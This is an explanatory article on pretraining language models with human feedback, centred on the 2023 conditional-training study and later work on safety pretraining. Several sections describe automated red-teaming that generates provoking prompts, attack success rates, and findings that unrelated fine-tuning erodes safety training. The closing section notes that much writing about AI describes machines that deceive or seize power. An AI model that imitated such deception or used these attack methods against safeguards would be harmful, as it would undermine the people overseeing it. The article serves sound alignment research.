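# Pretraining with human feedback: aligning language models during pretraining

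## How a model learns from text labelled good and bad

Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text scored for how well it fits human preferences. A separate program scores the text, for instance by how insulting it is, and the model learns from both the text and the scores from the start of training. Developers more commonly train a model on unscored text and correct its behaviour afterwards.

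*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed PHF and tested five versions of it on small models. Its eight authors worked at the University of Sussex, New York University, Northeastern University, the research organisation FAR AI and the AI company Anthropic, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. Ethan Perez had the original idea. Tomasz Korbak, then a doctoral student at Sussex, turned it into experiments and ran most of them with help from Kejian Shi, according to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which reprints the study as a chapter.

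Conditional training, the method that did best overall, puts a label, "good" or "bad", in front of each sentence of the training text. When someone uses the model, it is given the "good" label so that it produces text of that kind. In the 2023 experiments, this cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them, over billions of tokens of text, so that the tokens that really do come next get higher probabilities. The standard objective for this is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE):

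$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a document of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has probability 1/64, and training raises that probability.

The formula applies to an insult in the same way as to a recipe. Text from the internet contains abuse, private people's phone numbers and a lot of badly written code, and a model that has learned to make such text probable will sometimes produce it. The prompt can make bad output more likely. The forum post accompanying the paper, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to continue some buggy code. The likeliest continuation is more buggy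 code, so the model produces that, although the programmer wanted code that works. For the same reason, a model tends to agree with whatever opinion the prompt expresses. Improving the model's predictions does not fix this, and sometimes makes it imitate bad text more faithfully.

Developers usually deal with the problem by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset or objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of demonstrations of good behaviour and can be small. In one case cited in the thesis, 1,000 prompts and responses were enough to compete with more elaborate methods.

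The dominant of those more elaborate methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same conversation and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give the preferred response the higher number. Its training maximises $\log \sigma(r(x_1)-r(x_2))$, where $x_1$ is the preferred response, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that a person prefers $x_1$. Finally the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

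$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over texts $x$ that the model itself generates. The first term in the brackets is the reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. It grows as the model makes a text more probable than $\pi_0$ did, and $\beta$ scales it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Korbak explains in the thesis that the penalty is needed because, without it, the best possible solution is a model that outputs only the single highest-scoring text.

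PHF applies the idea of a reward to existing text. It requires only a reward function, which can be any rule or classifier that gives a piece of text a number. Korbak and colleagues used three. For toxicity, the reward was the negative of the probability that a comment is toxic, as estimated by a classifier called Detoxify. For private data, it was the negative of the number of names, addresses, card numbers and similar items per character, as counted by a detector called Scrubadub. For Python code, it was the negative of the number of violations of PEP8, the language's official style guide, per character. A model's misalignment score is the negative of the average reward of its outputs, so lower is better.

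The term "human feedback" is slightly loose here. Detoxify learned from a dataset of toxicity ratings, but the style checker applies written rules, and nobody rated any Python for the experiment. The thesis defines "human preferences" as the preferences of whoever designs the system.

### The case for acting during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues raised objections to each of the usual methods for correcting a base model's behavior after pretraining.

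A developer can put a safety filter on the finished model to block bad outputs, but in several studies cited in the paper, even the most effective filters let a large amount of undesirable text through. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but large language models tend to retain their training data, and this effect grows with model size. On this view, if a model has learned to imitate abuse for nearly all of its training, that behaviour will be hard to remove in the last few per cent. The paper's experiments test this claim directly.

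The obvious alternative is to delete the bad text before training starts. The paper gives two objections to this. First, deletion makes the model less capable, because good text is already scarce and a filter strict enough to catch everything undesirable also removes much useful text. Second, it makes the data less diverse. Earlier research had linked lower diversity to less robust models, and detoxification to stronger social biases and a risk of marginalising minority voices.

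The objection that filtering hurts capability depends on what one wants to delete. Toxicity runs through ordinary conversation, so removing it means removing a lot of conversation, while a narrower target removes less text. Researchers are still interested in filtering. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* belongs to a family of 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each, according to its model card. One is a baseline trained on unfiltered data, and the other 17 were trained on filtered data or with other safety interventions. According to the title of the accompanying paper, filtering builds safeguards that resist tampering.

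"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" (2023) concludes from these arguments that preferences should shape pretraining itself, even though text that violates them should stay in the training data. The model therefore has to learn from bad text without learning to produce it.

### Conditional training step by step

Conditional training meets the requirement by telling the model, during training, which text is which.

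The method first splits every document into segments. An automatic sentence splitter divides prose into sentences, while Python code is divided into lines. Sentences suit the toxicity classifier, Detoxify, because it was trained on short texts, mostly online comments. Earlier work on control labels put one label at the start of each document, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual segments worked substantially better. This makes sense for a long forum thread with one toxic sentence, where a single label would have to describe the whole thread.

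The reward function then scores each segment. Running it over the entire training set is the method's main extra computation. In a forum comment, Korbak conceded that PHF typically needs many more calls to the reward model than RLHF does, but pointed out that developers compute the scores once and can reuse them in any number of training runs. The reward model can also be far smaller than the model being trained.

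Each score meets a fixed threshold. Segments on the right side of it get the control token "good" in front of them, and the rest get "bad". A control token is a special item added to the vocabulary, so the model handles it exactly like a word, except that it never occurs in natural text. For a document with segments $x^1$ to $x^{n}$ and labels $c^1$ to $c^{n}$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^{n},x^{n})$$

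This is the same MLE formula applied to a document with extra tokens, so the training code needs no new loss function or reinforcement learning. The published settings for *hungry_saha*, one of the project's toxicity models, list the objective as MLE, with two additional tokens in the vocabulary.

About 1% of the training sentences, picked at random, had no label. The measure of general capability used text generated by GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, and that text has no labels. If every training sentence had a label, this text would be unlike the model's training data. Leaving out a few labels improved the capability measure slightly and did almost no harm to alignment.

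When somebody uses the finished model, generation starts from the "good" token, followed by any prompt. Because the labels are part of the text the model learns to predict, it also learns to predict which label comes next, and after a heated exchange that may well be "bad". The "bad" token is therefore blocked by setting its probability to zero at every step. In the toxicity and private-data experiments, "good" is blocked as well, so the single "good" at the start has to guide all the text that follows. In the code experiments, the model can generate a new "good" before each line, and these tokens are removed afterwards.

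### Three sentences and a threshold

In the paper, the toxicity threshold is 0.00056, and a sentence is labelled "good" if its reward is at least the threshold. But the toxicity reward is the negative of the probability of toxicity, so it can never be positive, and read literally, the rule would label every sentence "bad". The settings of *hungry_saha* contain the same positive figure. It works as an upper limit on the misalignment score, which for a single sentence is the probability of toxicity. For private data and code, the threshold is zero, so its sign doesn't matter, and a segment is "good" if the detector finds nothing.

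Now take an invented document of three sentences, with invented scores from the classifier.

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens at nine on weekdays. | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | good |
| My uncle mended the fence before the storm. | 0.0009 | −0.0009 | bad |
| Frankly, his whole plan is garbage. | 0.4 | −0.4 | bad |

The sentence about the shop scores below the threshold of 0.00056 and gets "good". The remark about the plan scores far above it and gets "bad". The sentence about the uncle and his fence also gets "bad", even though the classifier puts the chance that it is toxic at less than one in a thousand, because that is still above the threshold.

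Korbak wrote in the same forum discussion that the team had chosen cautious thresholds, labelling only about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the other 95% "bad". So in the toxicity experiment "bad" means something like "not among the very safest", and most of the text with that label is harmless. The "bad" label for private data is similarly broad. Scrubadub counts the names of places and organisations as well as people, so with a threshold of zero, a sentence that mentions Paris would be labelled "bad" if the detector caught the name.

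Suppose 5% of sentences are labelled "good" and the model learns the labelled data perfectly. If we ignore context and the unlabelled 1%, starting from "good" makes the shop sentence 20 times as probable as it is in the data as a whole (1/0.05) and reduces the probability of the fence and garbage sentences to zero. Starting from "bad" makes those two sentences only about 1.05 times as probable (1/0.95). "Good" therefore changes the output much more than "bad", which should produce something close to ordinary internet text, although Korbak reported that the models tended to produce toxic text after "bad".

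A strict threshold makes the model safer in "good" mode because few toxic sentences are labelled good by mistake, but it leaves only 5% of the data to show the model what "good" text looks like. The model also learns to predict the other 95%, which teaches it grammar, facts and the subject matter of conversations that a cautious classifier would reject. Korbak and colleagues set the threshold by trying several values and comparing both the misalignment score and the capability measure, so the 5% reflects a trade-off that they tuned on small models. Another reward function or a larger model could well need a different share.

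The arithmetic also connects conditional training to RLHF. Korbak argues in the thesis that RLHF with its KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, the standard procedure for updating a probability distribution on new evidence. The pretrained model $\pi_0$ is the starting point, the reward $r$ is the evidence, and the ideal result gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, so the reward shifts probability towards better text by degrees. Conditional training makes the same kind of update from coarser evidence, a yes-or-no label, and the model learns it during pretraining instead of in a later stage.

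### Where the idea came from

Putting a label in front of text to control what a model writes was an established technique by 2023, and researchers had used it to steer style since at least 2017. The best-known example is CTRL, a language model that Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, in which control tokens at the start of a document mark properties of the text that follows. Others had already used such labels to reduce toxicity. Korbak and colleagues labelled individual sentences using scores from a reward function, and compared this method with other ways of using the same scores in pretraining.

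The other origin of conditional training is offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good behaviour from a fixed record of past behaviour, some of it poor. A typical record is a robot's log of failed and successful attempts. Pure imitation would copy the failures along with the successes, and MLE has the same problem with internet text. The decision transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a sequence model trained on records of rewards, situations and actions. In use, it is given a high reward as part of its input and produces an action of the kind that went with high rewards in the record. Conditional training replaces the action with a sentence and the numerical reward with one of two tokens. Both methods keep the failures in the training data and mark them as failures.

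## The five methods compared

In 2023 Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same reward scores. Only conditional training puts labels in the text. Filtering leaves out low-scoring documents, unlikelihood training makes the model less likely to produce low-scoring segments, and two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning give higher-scoring segments more weight.

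### Filtering

Filtering averages the rewards of a document's segments, and the model learns only from documents with a high enough average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x)=\mathbf{1}[\bar{R}(x)>t]\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Here $\bar{R}(x)$ is the document's average reward and $t$ is the threshold. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals one when the average is above the threshold and zero otherwise. Documents that don't exceed the threshold add nothing to the objective, so in practice the developer deletes them. This leaves less text than the training budget allows for, so the model goes through it several times. In the discussion under their forum post, Korbak and colleagues said they kept the best-scoring 25%, which meant about four passes.

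Because filtering averages scores over whole documents, it can delete harmless sentences and keep toxic ones. The toxicity threshold amounted to an average toxicity probability of 0.00078. The invented document about the shop, the fence and the garbage plan averages about 0.13, so filtering would delete all three sentences because of one insult. But a document of a thousand sentences could contain the same insult and be kept, since the average would be only 0.0007 if the other 999 sentences scored 0.0003 each.

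The comparison wasn't quite even, because conditional training worked on single sentences while filtering worked on whole documents. Korbak acknowledges this "unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to the thesis. The team didn't filter within documents because they would then have needed further changes to make the model generate full documents.

Later work suggests that the filtering tested in 2023 was probably a weak form of the method and that a finer filter would have done better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving their knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens, and at 521 million parameters the token filter removed as much medical ability with less loss of biology knowledge. Both kinds of filter worked better as models grew.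 At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed less than one 7,000th of the computing power to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about one 30th to match the document-filtered model. Medical knowledge is a different target from toxicity, so these numbers don't carry over.

### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training treats good segments as MLE does. On bad segments, it trains the model to give the actual tokens a low probability:

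$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_{j}\log\left(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\right)$$

Here $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the second part. If the model gives a token in a bad segment a probability of 0.99, that token contributes $\log 0.01$, or about −4.6, a heavy penalty. At a probability of 0.01 the contribution is only about −0.01, so lowering the probability further would barely improve the objective.

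Unlikelihood training was introduced by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves. When a standard model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the word sequences it produced were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The token-level version in that paper penalises tokens that have already appeared in the passage and, at the same position, raises the probability of the correct next token. On bad segments, the 2023 version applies only the penalty. Since it doesn't raise the probability of a better token, the lost probability is spread over all the other tokens, mostly those that were already likely.

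This is a problem if many bad segments consist of ordinary language. For toxicity, the threshold was again 0.00078, and the harmless sentence about the uncle and his fence scored 0.0009. Unlikelihood training would therefore lower the probability of every word in it, including "my" and "the".

### Weighting segments by reward

Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text and gives each segment a weight:

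$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\,\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$$

A segment with a reward of zero has a weight of one, as in MLE, and segments with lower rewards have smaller weights. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the reward decreases. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced the method in 2007 to control robots.

The method is weak here because its weights penalize bad text only mildly. For toxicity, the published value of $\beta$ is 1 and the reward lies between −1 and 0, so the shop sentence has a weight of 0.9997 and the garbage sentence 0.67. Even a sentence that is certain to be toxic has a weight of 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate it, only more slowly. For private data and Python style, $\beta$ is 10. A sentence with one private item every 50 characters then has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998, which is hardly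 different from MLE. The team chose $\beta$ by trying several values and weighing misalignment against capability, so sharper weights presumably reduced capability too much.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with what one would have expected. A small addition to the language model, a single linear layer, learns to estimate at each token the reward that the segment will get. Subtracting this estimate $V_\theta$ from the actual reward gives the advantage, $A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V_\theta(x^i_j)$, and the objective is

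$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_{i,j}\log \pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\exp(A(x^i_j)/\beta)-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}\left[V_\theta(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\right]^2$$

The first sum trains the language model and the second trains the estimate, with $\alpha$ dividing the effort between them.

If a sentence starts innocently, with an estimated reward of −0.05, and an insult then lowers the reward to −0.4, the advantage is −0.35 and, with $\beta=1$, the weight drops to 0.70. But in the middle of a heated argument, the estimate may already be −0.4. The advantage is then zero and the weight is one, so the model learns the insult at full strength. As the estimate improves, all the weights move closer to one. Subtracting the expected reward helps a robot learn which of its actions made a difference, but the aim here was to keep insults out of the output, whether or not they were predictable.

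Weighting, filtering and labelling are still the usual options for training on data of varying quality. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares all three for models that control robots.

### Three tasks and two measures

All the models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the best amount for a model of this size according to the scaling laws of the time. The models for the toxicity and private data tasks trained on 1.95 million documents sampled from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. Those for the Python style task trained on 1.5 million code files from GitHub. The team tuned the learning rate and the batch size (the number of text samples used for each parameter update) separately for every method and task.

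The scorers were the same ones used in training. Detoxify is a neural network with about 124 million parameters, as large as the models whose training text it scored. Scrubadub combines fixed patterns with a small model that recognises names. Pycodestyle checked the Python code line by line, although whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it.

To calculate the misalignment score, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each trained model. They used no prompt, except for the "good" label with conditional training. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens and excluded the least likely ones, so the texts were somewhat tamer than samples from the model's full distribution.

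The main measure of capability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The team drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and computed

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}},\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

If GPT-3 assigns a text a thousand times the probability that the small model does, that text adds about 6.9 to the sum, so a low result means that the small model also assigns high probability to the kind of text GPT-3 writes. For code, the team used OpenAI's Codex model instead of GPT-3. The measure puts PHF at a disadvantage, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-3 was trained with plain MLE and sometimes writes offensive text, so a model that has learned to avoid such text differs more from GPT-3 even if it has lost no useful ability. The team chose this measure because it was sensitive to the worst failures, such as endless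 repetition.

### Misalignment against capability

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 under MLE and 0.0011 under conditional training, about 13 times lower. Each score is the probability that a text is toxic, as estimated by Detoxify, so the averages are not shares of toxic texts. Because an average can hide a few very bad outputs, the paper also reports the expected worst score among 25 samples, where the reductions were about the same size. Under conditional training and filtering, scores were still falling when training ended.

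On the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the lowest KL from GPT-3 of the five methods. It was also the only method on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures at once. Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest misalignment on all three tasks and beat conditional training on Python style. (A figure caption in the paper describes conditional training as strictly optimal on that task, but the text reports a better score for filtering.) However, filtering lost more capability than any other method on private data and Python style.

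Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little to reduce private data or improve Python style. The two weighted methods lost a significant amount of capability and were only slightly better aligned than MLE, which fits the mild weights they gave to bad text.

### Benchmarks and diversity

Because KL from GPT-3 is a rough gauge, the team added standard tests, including GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned the toxicity and private-data models on eight of these tasks and left out the Python models, which had trained on code. These scores measure how useful a model's internal representations are, regardless of what it tends to write.

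| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, private-data models |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0, and a model with no pretraining scored 53.4. Reward-weighted regression on toxicity therefore kept only a small part of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training lost at most 0.7 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated fine-tuning runs. The team didn't repeat the pretraining, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between pretraining runs.

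Batch size may also explain the weighted methods' low scores on toxicity. Both used a batch size of 1,024 there, while the other methods used 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. On private data, all the methods used 64, and the weighted methods came close to MLE or slightly above it. The comparison isn't clean, because $\beta$ also differed and the team had picked the larger batches for their better training loss. Still, the 58.2 is weak evidence against weighting itself.

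LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than MLE in both the toxicity and private-data experiments. Most of the other methods were less accurate than MLE, especially in the toxicity experiment. Unlikelihood training matched MLE on private data but did very badly on toxicity, probably because it had pushed the model away from so many ordinary sentences.

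Conditional training did worse than MLE on HumanEval, which tests whether short programs written by the model work when run. MLE led the PHF methods by more than it did on the language tests, and only filtering caught up, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Both weighted methods matched or beat conditional training. Conditional training may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers ran the test. In training, nearly every line of code had followed a label. On HumanEval, the researchers put one "good" label at the start and blocked both labels after that, so the model had to write whole functions in a format it had rarely seen. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

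A model could also look safe by repeating the same bland text. To check for this, the team measured how varied the vocabulary was across 2,048 samples and how often words recurred within a sample. No method caused a large change in either measure. Conditional training, and to a lesser degree filtering, reduced variety across samples, while the other three methods slightly increased repetition within a sample.

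### Ten rounds of red-teaming

Unprompted text is weak evidence of how a model responds when someone tries to provoke it, so Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, to write provoking prompts automatically. They started with a pool of human-written prompts and scored each one by the average misalignment of the model's responses, using 512 responses per prompt. They then gave InstructGPT four prompts from the pool, picking higher-scoring prompts with higher probability, and had it write 20 new ones. They ran this process for ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for every model and task.

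Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and private data, conditional training still scored up to ten times lower than MLE after ten rounds. According to Korbak and colleagues' forum post, conditional training's scores after the tenth round were much lower than MLE's after the first.

Unlikelihood training did best on toxicity by a wide margin. The most effective prompt listed in the paper drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the MLE model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. A comparison on a fixed set of difficult prompts gave the same result, so it wasn't an artifact of the search. But the unlikelihood model had also done very badly on LAMBADA, and a model that makes poor use of the preceding text may be hard to prompt into toxic output. On private data, unlikelihood training was the least robust method, behind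 even MLE.

Conditional training compares less well with MLE in the worst cases than on average. On private data, the most effective prompt listed for the conditional model drew 0.058 items per character, against 0.036 for the MLE model. On Python style the figures were 0.71 and 0.41, although that score also counted violations in the prompt itself. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so for some purposes these figures matter more than the average over the pool.

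The scores of every PHF method kept rising through all ten rounds, with no clear plateau. A more persistent attacker would presumably have raised them further, and the paper says that the models are not safe in all settings.

### What the scores can establish

The models were very small even for 2023, at less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-3. When asked in the forum whether the results would change at billions of parameters, Korbak said the team wasn't sure. Misalignment had kept falling as the models trained on more data, which he took as weak evidence that the method would also work with larger models. The evidence is weak because adding training data is different from adding parameters. A year later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still found little research on how PHF scales with model size, the complexity of the preferences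 or the amount of feedback.

The preferences were narrow too, and the forum post calls the three tasks "toy tasks". A short program can often recognise a phone number or a missing space from a single line, but whether a sentence is false or manipulative usually depends on facts outside it. People also disagree about what they prefer. In studies that Korbak cites in the thesis, two people judging the same pair of model outputs agreed only 68 to 72% of the time. Korbak also reports the criticism that a single number can't express the diversity of human preferences. One could use several labels for several qualities, as the forum post suggests, but the 2023 experiments tried only one at a time.

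The most direct objection to the factor of 13 is that the same classifier, Detoxify, was used both to choose which training sentences to label "good" and to score what the model wrote after "good". If Detoxify gives a low score to a contemptuous remark in polite words, the remark is labelled "good", the model learns to produce others like it, and they count as harmless in the evaluation. The reverse error would also go unnoticed. If Detoxify rates harmless text about some minority as risky, a model prompted with "good" will avoid the subject, and its misalignment score will improve.

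The objection is weaker for Python style, where the scorer checks written rules and comes close to being the preference itself. It is strongest for toxicity, the source of the headline result. The red-teaming doesn't resolve it because it used the same scorers. GLUE, LAMBADA and HumanEval don't depend on those scorers, but they measure capability.

In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues accept that such scorers are limited and open to exploitation, but say that PHF can use better ones as they appear. They also argue that conditional training is less likely than RLHF to exploit a scorer's mistakes, because it only imitates text that scored well enough and never searches for the text with the highest reward. That is a good reason to expect fewer bizarre outputs that the classifier happens to score well. But the model still copies mistakes in the labels. To find those, the team would have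 needed a second classifier or human readers to judge the samples, and the paper reports neither.

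## Feedback from the start or feedback added later

Korbak and colleagues claim that PHF works better than a short correction after pretraining. This matters because PHF requires a developer to score a whole training set and pretrain a model on it, which would waste a lot of computation if a short correction worked as well. They tested the claim on the same three tasks as before by starting the feedback at different points in training.

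### The 2023 comparison

The team took two saved copies of each ordinary MLE model, one from halfway through training and one from the 90% mark. They trained these copies on the remaining text (1.66 billion and about 300 million tokens, respectively) with each of the five feedback methods. The text came in the same order as in the original runs, and every model saw about 3.3 billion tokens in total. The models differed in whether feedback covered all of their training, the last half or the last tenth. Even a tenth is a larger share than in the fine-tuning projects the team cites, which used between 0.1% and 1.6% of their training budgets for fine-tuning.

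Conditional training from the start scored better than every run that added feedback later. For private data, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. (The paper gives the 0.0023 for "3.3B tokens", evidently a slip for 300 million.) Adding feedback only in the last half left 1.4 times as much private data in the output as feedback throughout, and adding it only in the last tenth left 1.8 times as much. The paper describes the advantage over feedback in the last tenth as "two to three times", which is more than its figures support.

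The gap was wider under red-teaming. On the private-data task, the attacker needed ten rounds to get the model trained with feedback throughout to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Across the tasks, using feedback throughout training always beat adding it for the last tenth, and usually beat adding it for the last half.

These results show that more feedback is better, but they are weaker evidence that early feedback is better. The model with feedback throughout training also received about eleven times as much of it as the model given feedback only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback.

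The models that switched to conditional training late were also at a disadvantage because the two control tokens were new to them. The team gave these tokens starting values close to the average of those of the existing tokens, but alignment and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

The comparison's biggest omission is RLHF, the method that most developers were using at the time. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results couldn't compete with supervised fine-tuning. That attempt used a model of 124 million parameters, so it is weak evidence of how well RLHF works on a large one.

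### The Fresh Start Hypothesis

Korbak and his co-authors explained their result with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, the hypothesis that it is easier to learn desirable behaviour than to forget undesirable behaviour. They said they had no strong evidence for it, only the circumstantial evidence that language models, especially large ones, tend to retain their training data. But fine-tuning with feedback actively rewards a model for dropping bad behaviour, and they thought it unclear whether the behaviour would persist in the same way.

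Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a theory of that stubbornness and some experiments. They treat a language model as a compression program, since text that a model finds probable takes fewer bits to store. The model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset. If somebody then trains it on a little extra data, it gets worse at compressing both, and under the theory's assumptions the two rates are related by

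$$\frac{d\gamma_{2}}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{1}}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$ and the alignment data $\mathcal{D}_2$, $l$ is the amount of extra data relative to $\mathcal{D}_2$, and $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to spring back "elasticity".

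In one experiment they fine-tuned two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly and then levelled off, and it fell fastest in the models that had seen the most safe examples. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

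This is a good reason to distrust small corrections at the end of training, but a weaker reason to start feedback early. None of these experiments put preferences into pretraining, and Ji and colleagues say that the cost kept them from testing elasticity over the whole course of training. The formula also includes only the sizes of the datasets, not their order. Taken at face value, it implies that a large amount of feedback would last equally well whenever the model received it.

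### Labels and rewritten text in larger models

Google used control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, and Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results for toxicity. Developers may therefore not need to label all their data, but this result doesn't show whether they should add labels from the start or later.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of those in the 2023 study, on 600 billion tokens. Classifiers gave each web document a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5. Another language model rewrote moderately harmful documents as educational text and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. It then turned those dialogues into articles that explain the moral point.

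The team also inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions throughout unsafe text. The tag resembles the "bad" token of conditional training, but developers use it to filter candidate continuations. As the model writes, the generation program keeps several candidates and discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the tag coming next.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Before any post-training it was 44% for a standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning with some refusal examples then brought every model close to zero, so at this point late correction seemed to have worked perfectly well. But when the team went on to fine-tune the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, the standard model went back up to 38.8%. The team added the interventions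 one at a time and measured each version after the mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and filtered generation | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made things worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

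They also tested timing directly, by comparing tags in pretraining with tags that appear only in instruction tuning. After training on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% with the early tags and 30% with the late ones. Timing doesn't seem to be the only difference between the two models. The late-tag model had standard pretraining, while the early-tag model's 8% matches the result for the complete recipe, so it seems to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those had already brought the rate down to 20% without any tags.

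In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team started the same interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning, and the model that started at 20% stayed safest after the training on mathematics. With filtered generation, starting at 0% was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. However, the models that started later were still more robust to attacks automatically optimised for each model.

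So it isn't always best to start the interventions at the very beginning. But this delay differs from the one in the 2023 study. Sam and colleagues trained their models only on safe text until the interventions started, whereas the 2023 models had spent at least half of their training imitating unfiltered internet text. A model trained only on safe text has little to unlearn, so the result doesn't count against the Fresh Start Hypothesis.

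### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added new documents to the ordinary training text, without scoring or labelling that text. They suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or seize power. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might then behave like those machines.

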